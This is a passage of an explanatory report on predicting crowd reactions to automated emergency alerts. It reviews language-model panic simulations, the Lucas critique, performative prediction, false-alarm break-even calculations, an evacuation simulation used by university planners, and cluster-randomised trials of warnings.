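| ECR-Chain (language model with reasoning steps) | 50.5% | 790 | 19% |
| Language model with a simple prompt | 48.0% | 3,187 | 379% |
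| LAIDSim (language model with social spread) | 37.6% | 6,985 | 950% |

PanicCognitivePath classified 10.68 percentage points more users correctly than E-USIM, the most accurate of the 12 methods it was compared with. That is a real improvement on this dataset, but even E-USIM was barely more accurate than assuming that everyone would stay calm, which is correct for 64.26% of users.

The predicted peak was within 7.07% of the actual number and came two steps, or six hours, late. But a total can be accurate even when many individual predictions are wrong. The published error rates imply that PanicCognitivePath predicted panic for 3,231 users, close to the 3,240 labeled as panicked. It placed about 3,150 of them in the group that panicked at landfall, but only about 1,700 belonged there. Roughly half of the other 1,450 or so panicked later, and the rest never panicked.

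It also found only 69 of the 1,076 users who panicked later. Liu and colleagues explain that half of these users' first "panic" tweets mentioned problems the system had no information about, such as power cuts, evacuation or damage. This explanation is fair, but it raises another doubt about the labels, because someone who tweets that the lights have gone out may just be reporting a power cut.

Replacing the language model with rules based on personality scores reduced accuracy to 23% and raised the predicted peak to 2,685. Letting the language model decide everything also led to far too much panic. Combining the language model with fixed rules worked best, but the researchers set some thresholds partly by tuning and tested the system only on Hurricane Sandy. It may do worse in an earthquake, in another country or on a platform where people write differently.

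The 2025 study found the opposite error on the same collection of tweets. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 directly which users would panic, the models identified 1% or fewer of the users who did. The two studies used different models, prompts and tasks, so their results do not show which difference mattered. But an unaided language model can be wrong in either direction, so a deployer cannot correct for its bias by always lowering its estimate.

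PsychoAgent, the system from the 2025 study, reached 86% accuracy on an easier task that did not involve timing. It wrote tweets that each user might post, and a classifier judged whether they showed panic. The same classifier had labelled most of the real tweets, so PsychoAgent could score well by predicting what the classifier would flag, whether or not a person would see panic in the tweet.

### Does a simulated crowd behave like a real one?

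Language models learn from human writing, including news reports and fiction in which crowds panic, so an agent may scream and run because crowds do so in stories. This could look realistic to viewers who know the same stories. Neither Durupinar's experiments nor the Hurricane Sandy studies test this hypothesis, because they do not compare the agents with what people physically did in an emergency.

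The results so far only partly match the panic myth. Anxious crowds simulated with Gemini behaved much as the myth would predict, but the GPT-4o mini agents stayed calm, and some models greatly underestimated panic on Twitter. Companies train models to avoid extreme or upsetting language, which could make simulated people unusually calm. Liu and colleagues suspected that this training had hidden some panicked users in their 2025 study.

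Liu and colleagues cite two studies which found that the emotions language models produce differ systematically from people's, which is a reason for caution about simulated emotions in general. However, Durupinar cites a 2025 evacuation study by Yang and colleagues, who reported that adding a language model made behaviour more realistic than older rules did. The strength of this evidence depends on whether "realistic" means close to records of real evacuations or merely convincing.

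The phone-charger explosion on a London train in 2017 could provide a small test of a simulation, because researchers used video to record how 40 passengers first reacted. A modeller could give agents only what the passengers could see and hear, without words such as "panic" or "terrified" in the prompt, and compare the agents' first actions with the passengers'. With so few passengers, the margin of error on the 23% who ran is about 13 percentage points either way, so a simulation in which 30% ran would pass and one in which 80% ran would fail. The passengers also influenced one another, which makes the true margin wider.

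Such a test should cover several events and language models, because one good match could be luck. The modeller should choose the settings using some events and keep others back for the final comparison. Famous disasters are poor choices because a language model's training data may include what happened, and the model could repeat it. Events from after its training ended would be better.

The British false alarms allow a more direct test of whether agents repeat popular stories, because news articles described more pushing and screaming than video clips showed. If simulated crowds consistently resembled the articles more than the clips, the agents would probably be reproducing how people write about frightened crowds.

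## Testing an intervention before rollout

People may behave differently once they know about a new intervention, so a simulation that matches every past emergency in its test set can still mislead a deployer. Before a rollout, the deployer needs to test how people respond to the intervention itself, preferably on a small enough scale that mistakes do little harm.

### Why past behaviour can mislead

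In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, criticised the statistical models that economists used to compare policies. In outline, the models took this form:

next state = F(current state, policy, people's habits, chance)

Economists estimated people's habits from past data, then predicted the effects of a new policy by assuming those habits would stay the same. Lucas objected that the habits are decisions that depend partly on what people expect the policy to be, so a new policy changes them too. This is now called the Lucas critique.

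One of his examples was inflation. Suppose, using invented figures, that each percentage point of unexpected inflation raises output by 0.5%. If people expect 2% inflation, output will be 1% higher than usual in years when inflation is 4%. A government might conclude from these years that it can raise output by raising inflation. But if it keeps inflation at 4%, people come to expect 4% and the gain disappears. Similarly, price data from before a halt rule existed don't include the sales that the rule would provoke.

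Lucas thought responses to a clearly announced rule could be forecast, at least in principle, but not responses to a series of unexplained decisions. He concluded that policymakers who want to predict how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence." This advice can have a drawback for a deployer, because traders can use a published trigger to decide when to sell.

The critique matters less when people have no time to plan around an intervention. Someone with ten seconds' warning of an earthquake cannot plan much, so reactions to earlier alerts are a better guide to what people will do. But people's trust in the alerts can still change over the years.

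### When retraining settles

A deployer may hope to solve the problem by retraining an AI system on new data each time behaviour changes. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) shows when this works for forecasts that change the outcomes they predict.

Let *θ* stand for the settings of the deployed rule, and *D*(*θ*) for the distribution of data that results from using it. If ℓ(*Z*; *θ*) is the penalty for the rule's error on one observation *Z*, the rule's true performance is

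*PR*(*θ*) = average of ℓ(*Z*; *θ*) when *Z* comes from *D*(*θ*)

The rule affects both the penalty and the data. Retraining takes only the penalty into account, because it looks for the rule that would have done best on data produced by the previous rule:

new *θ* = the *θ* with the lowest average ℓ(*Z*; *θ*) when *Z* comes from *D*(old *θ*)

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a single rule if

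*ε* < *γ*/*β*

Here *ε* limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the rule. *γ* is the least the penalty curves around its minimum, and *β* is the most the penalty's slope can change when the rule or the data change. In words, retraining settles if people respond weakly enough to changes in the rule, but may never settle if they respond more strongly.

Suppose a city publishes a forecast of the share of drivers who will leave immediately after a flood alert. The more drivers the forecast says will leave, the more people stay at home to avoid a traffic jam. After each flood, the city uses the latest outcome as its next forecast. With squared error as the penalty, *γ* and *β* are equal, so the forecasts settle if *ε* is below 1. (The figures are invented.)

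| Strength of response (*ε*) | Share who leave when the forecast is *f* | Successive forecasts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30% − 0.5*f* | 30, 15, 22.5, 18.8, 20.6 … settles at 20 |
| 1 | 40% − *f* | 30, 10, 30, 10 … |
| 1.5 | 50% − 1.5*f*, but never below 0 | 30, 5, 42.5, 0, 50, 0, 50 … |

### Why a settled rule may not be the best

The forecast of 20% in the first row is accurate, but if the road jams when more than 15% of drivers leave, issuing that forecast will lead to a jam every time. A forecast of 30% would bring the share down to 15%, but it would be false, and drivers would eventually stop believing it. The city would do better to change the response itself, for example by asking districts to leave at different times. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) also distinguishes predicting accurately from steering people towards a particular outcome.

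A settled rule may not be the most accurate one. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the prediction. With one set of values (*μ* = *ε* = 0.2 in their formula), the settled rule predicts a 75% chance of heads for one kind of coin, and 75% of those coins land heads. If a rule predicts 83% instead, only 77% land heads, but its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 compared with 0.188) because the exaggerated prediction makes the outcome less uncertain. The gap between the settled rule and the most accurate one shrinks as the prediction's effect on the outcome weakens.

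Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that forecasters can always find predictions that match outcomes on average after people react, but that these may be useless. If depositors trusted a published forecast so completely that a bank run happened with whatever probability it stated, a forecast of 50% would be right on average but would leave everyone unsure whether a run would happen. A forecast of 0% would also be right, and nobody would run.

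More retraining cannot reveal a better rule of this kind. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) explains that finding the best rule means comparing it with others on the data those other rules would have produced. A deployer therefore has to try several rules, or at least simulate them.

Retraining can also make a model underestimate a danger because its alerts have reduced the harm. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that later looks wrong because people acted on it. Similarly, suppose floods of a certain size used to injure 20 people, and alerts have cut this to five. A model retrained only on recent floods might classify them as nearly harmless and stop sending alerts. To avoid this, the deployer should record which floods had alerts and estimate how many people would have been injured without the alerts.

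### A procedure for deployers

The research covered so far suggests six steps. The example here is an AI system that will send flood alerts to phones in a river town.

1. **List who can see or foresee the intervention.** Besides the people who receive the alert, the list should include neighbours who see them leave, and residents who watch the river gauge and guess that an alert is coming.
2. **Ask whether acting early pays.** Nobody gains by beating a neighbour to their own upstairs rooms, but a driver may gain by reaching the only bridge first. In that case, the town needs a second route or staggered departures.
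3. **Choose a model that matches the answer.** A bank-run model suits a race for something scarce, and a threshold model suits people who copy others. For the bridge, the town also needs a traffic model. The equations matter less than whether the model includes the reaction that could do harm.
4. **Vary the uncertain assumptions.** The deployer should run the model across the whole plausible range of each assumption and look for points where a small change reverses the result. With language-model agents, it should also try different language models.
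5. **Test a false alarm and a failed correction.** One test should assume that the alert is false and that the correction takes 38 minutes, as in Hawaii. Another should assume that some people never receive the correction.
6. **Set conditions for stopping.** Before launch, the deployer should decide what result would suspend the system, who can suspend it and what people will hear when that happens.

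### How many false alerts cancel the benefit

Suppose each true alert prevents eight injuries and each false one causes two, perhaps through falls and car crashes. (All the figures in this example are invented.) With *T* true alerts and *F* false ones, the number of injuries prevented overall is

8*T* − 2*F*

The benefit disappears when there are four false alerts for every true one. If half of the recipients ignore true alerts, each true alert prevents only four injuries, and the benefit disappears at two false alerts for every true one.

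That calculation assumes that people still respond fully to false alerts. If they cannot tell false alerts from true ones and ignore half of each, a false alert also does half as much harm. The break-even point then stays at four, but the system prevents only half as many injuries.

Failed corrections also add to the harm from false alerts. Suppose a false alert causes two injuries when the correction works and 12 when it fails. If one correction in ten fails, the average rises from two injuries per false alert to three.

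| Case | Prevented per true alert | Caused per false alert | Break-even: false alerts per true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone responds | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Half ignore true alerts | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Half ignore all alerts | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| One correction in ten fails | 8 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Half ignore true alerts and one correction in ten fails | 4 | 3 | 1.3 |

When threats are rare, even a detector with human review can produce about 12 false alarms for each real one, a ratio that would fail in every row. The deployer of an automated trading freeze likewise has to weigh needless freezes against the price falls that freezing prevents.

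The table assumes that injuries are proportional to the number of people who respond. If people follow one another or compete for the same road, twice as many people responding could lead to far more than twice as many injuries.

The deployer could use the same figures to set a stopping rule, such as suspending the system if its first five alerts are all false. If alerts are independent, a system that sends one false alert per true one has a 3% chance of being suspended under this rule (0.5^5). At four false alerts per true one the chance is 33%, and at 12 it is 67%. Suspending after three false alerts instead would raise the last two chances to 51% and 79%, but would raise the first to 12.5%. If alerts are rare, any such rule may take years to work, so the deployer should also count the injuries after each false alert and measure how long each correction takes.

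### How emergency planners used simulated people

*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes 16 months of work with a university's emergency-preparedness team. The researchers built a simulation of people leaving the university's graduation ceremony. In the final version, the language model GPT-4.1 generated each simulated person's actions and speech, while fixed rules controlled walking and collisions. The AI was used for emergency planning, and people would still issue the warnings.

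The simulation went through five versions, which changed mainly because planners said what was missing.

| Version | Agents | What it simulated | What planners made of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Students sharing messages after a lockdown announcement | Doubted it, because they could not check it against real conversations |
| 2 | 500 | Students leaving a simplified stadium | Asked for aisles, disabled people, volunteers and the real announcement |
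| 3 | 3,000 | A realistic stadium, with volunteer coordinators | Used recordings to train volunteers |
| 4 | About 13,000 | Families as well as students | Found that it matched an ordinary exit |
| 5 | About 13,000 | Severe weather and bomb threats | Changed training and procedures |

The researchers added families to the simulation after watching the real ceremony in May 2025. More than half of those present were relatives or friends, and the worst congestion formed near their seats as students went to find them. Sime had found that people in the Summerland fire were also drawn towards their companions. One planner had already brought up families after seeing an earlier version of the simulation, although nobody had mentioned them in the first interviews. Showing experts a flawed simulation can therefore prompt them to share knowledge they would not otherwise think to offer.

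The planners had been dissatisfied with tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an emergency around a map. One said that these exercises assume a "blank human" and that everyone behaves the same way. The simulation instead let the planners see where and when crowds would meet. For example, they noticed that congestion formed well before the exits because students heading for distant exits crossed paths.

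For the last version, the researchers measured how long it took 80% of the agents to leave. Moving the coordinators, which the planners had expected to help, made little difference. Opening an unused exit in the north-west corner cut the time by 23% in the severe-weather scenario. A planner suggested another exit behind the stage, but it helped less in the simulation, so the team dropped the idea.

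The team adopted separate procedures for different emergencies and trained coordinators to direct distant groups as well as nearby ones. It referred the north-west exit for a formal feasibility review. The team could not control some changes for bomb threats, because the police take charge in those cases.

The planners trusted the simulation in emergencies because it had reproduced a routine exit that lasted about 20 minutes. Lucas's argument is a reason for caution, since a model that predicts behaviour well under familiar conditions can fail when they change. People who hear of a bomb may not walk, wait or look for relatives as they do after a ceremony. Li, Das and Shirado acknowledge that they could not observe behaviour under threat and did not test whether the changes made anyone safer.

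They also did not compare the simulation with a conventional crowd model. The extra exit may help mostly because of the stadium's shape, which such models can represent without a language model. The language model probably matters more for studying the wording of announcements or how families regroup, but those results are also the hardest to check.

### Drills and test alerts

Drills can supply some of the missing evidence because real people take part. Li, Das and Shirado suggest using drills to check whether volunteers trained with the simulation act differently. They also cite Daniel Nilsson and Anders Johansson, who used evacuation experiments in a cinema to study how people influence one another at the start. In a drill, a deployer can measure how long people hesitate, whom they follow and which exits they choose.

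If people know about a drill beforehand, they have no reason to check whether the alarm is real, so they may leave sooner than they would in an emergency. An unannounced drill avoids this but can frighten people or be mistaken for the real thing, as happened in Hawaii. The deployer should therefore warn the emergency services, have a correction ready and tell participants the truth soon afterwards.

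A national test alert can uncover technical faults and show how many people notice the sound. When the British government sent one to phones across the country in April 2023, many customers of the mobile network Three did not receive it. The alert could not show how many people would flee from a real warning, because the government had announced the test in advance and the message said there was no danger.

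In a survey straight after a test, researchers could still ask whether people understood the message, whom they contacted and whether they turned off future alerts. The last question matters because the test itself could reduce the number of people the system reaches.

### Why ordinary randomised tests mislead

In an ordinary randomised test, researchers choose at random who receives an alert and compare those people with everyone else. They usually assume that one person's alert does not affect anyone else's outcome.

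Suppose a town has 2,000 cars and a single road that can carry 1,000 of them before a flood arrives. Researchers alert half of the drivers, chosen at random. All 1,000 escape and none of the others do, so the alert seems to save everyone who gets it. But if the town alerts all 2,000 drivers, only 1,000 can escape. A test can also understate an alert's effect. If people who get the alert warn their neighbours, both groups respond and the alert appears to do nothing.

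*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) found displacement of this kind in a French programme that helped young people look for work. After eight months, participants were more likely to have a stable job. But the gains did not last, and they came partly at the expense of job seekers outside the programme, so there was very little net benefit.

Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) could detect this because they randomised in two steps. They first assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of job seekers to help (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%), then chose that share at random within each market. This let them compare untreated people in markets where many received help with people in markets where nobody did. The 200-town trial suggested for content warnings would use the same design.

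An experiment at the rental company Airbnb illustrates how large the error can be. In *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*, Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2020) grouped listings that the same customers tended to view. In a quarter of the groups, they raised or lowered fees listing by listing. In the rest, they gave every listing in a group the same fee. They estimated that bias accounted for 32.6% of the effect on bookings measured in the listing-by-listing test. Guests put off by a higher fee could book a similar listing with a lower one, which made the effect of the fee look larger than it was.

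A second Airbnb experiment, on price suggestions from a machine-learning model, was too small to show whether there was any such bias. Nobody in either experiment was frightened, so the 32.6% figure should not be applied to alerts. But people competing for the same road or petrol pump affect one another in much the same way.

### Randomising whole areas

A deployer can reduce this bias by giving everyone in an area or social network the same treatment. According to *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026), this works best when people have many connections within their group and few outside it. For an evacuation, the right group might be everyone who uses the same road.

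The groups can differ from the start, for example if most of the wealthy towns happen to receive the alert. *Estimating Causal Effects in Networks with Cluster-Based Bandits* (2025) describes how to remedy this by pairing similar groups and choosing one of each pair at random to receive the alert.

Randomising groups also makes a test less precise, because people in the same place tend to resemble one another. If each group contains *m* people and the correlation between them is *ρ*, the test is about as informative as one with this many independent people:

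total number of people ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

For example, Jagnani and Pande (2019), in *Experimental Evaluation of a Flood Forecasting Tool*, planned a trial of flood warnings in the Indian state of Bihar. They planned to survey 5,000 households in 319 panchayats (local government areas that typically contain two to five villages), or about 16 households per panchayat. If *ρ*, the correlation between outcomes for households in the same panchayat, were 0.05 (an invented value), the survey would be as informative as one of about 2,900 independent households.

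Google's machine-learning flood-forecasting system triggers alerts on Android phones in every area studied. In 160 of these areas, chosen at random, volunteers also spread each warning by loudspeaker, by telephone and from door to door. It made sense to randomise whole areas because households usually hear about flood alerts from other people in their community, according to *Disseminating Flood Warnings to Increase Disaster Preparedness in India* by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials.

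J-PAL's *Flood Early Warning Systems for Rural Populations in South Asia* reports that communities with volunteers were 28% more likely to receive any alert in the 2022 flood season. Inland households in these communities were 42.8% more likely to take protective action before a flood than inland households elsewhere. These are relative increases, so their practical importance depends on how many people received alerts or took action without volunteers. The protective-action result covers only inland households and would be less convincing if the researchers chose that group after seeing the data.

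The trial is good evidence that people can extend the reach of an automated warning. It does not test the forecasts themselves, because both groups received the phone alerts. The reported results also do not cover fear or responses to false alarms. To measure those, a deployer would have to add survey questions about them and record what happened after each false alert.

### Legal duties to test

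European Union rules that took effect in 2018 already require investment firms to consider some collective effects of their trading algorithms. Firms must test the algorithms before using them and make sure they do not contribute to disorderly trading.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A dangerous rush caused by a false alert could reasonably count as such a risk. However, the article on risk management does not mention collective reactions, and not every alert system will be classed as high-risk. A public authority buying an alert system could still require the supplier to test a false alarm and a failed correction before launch.
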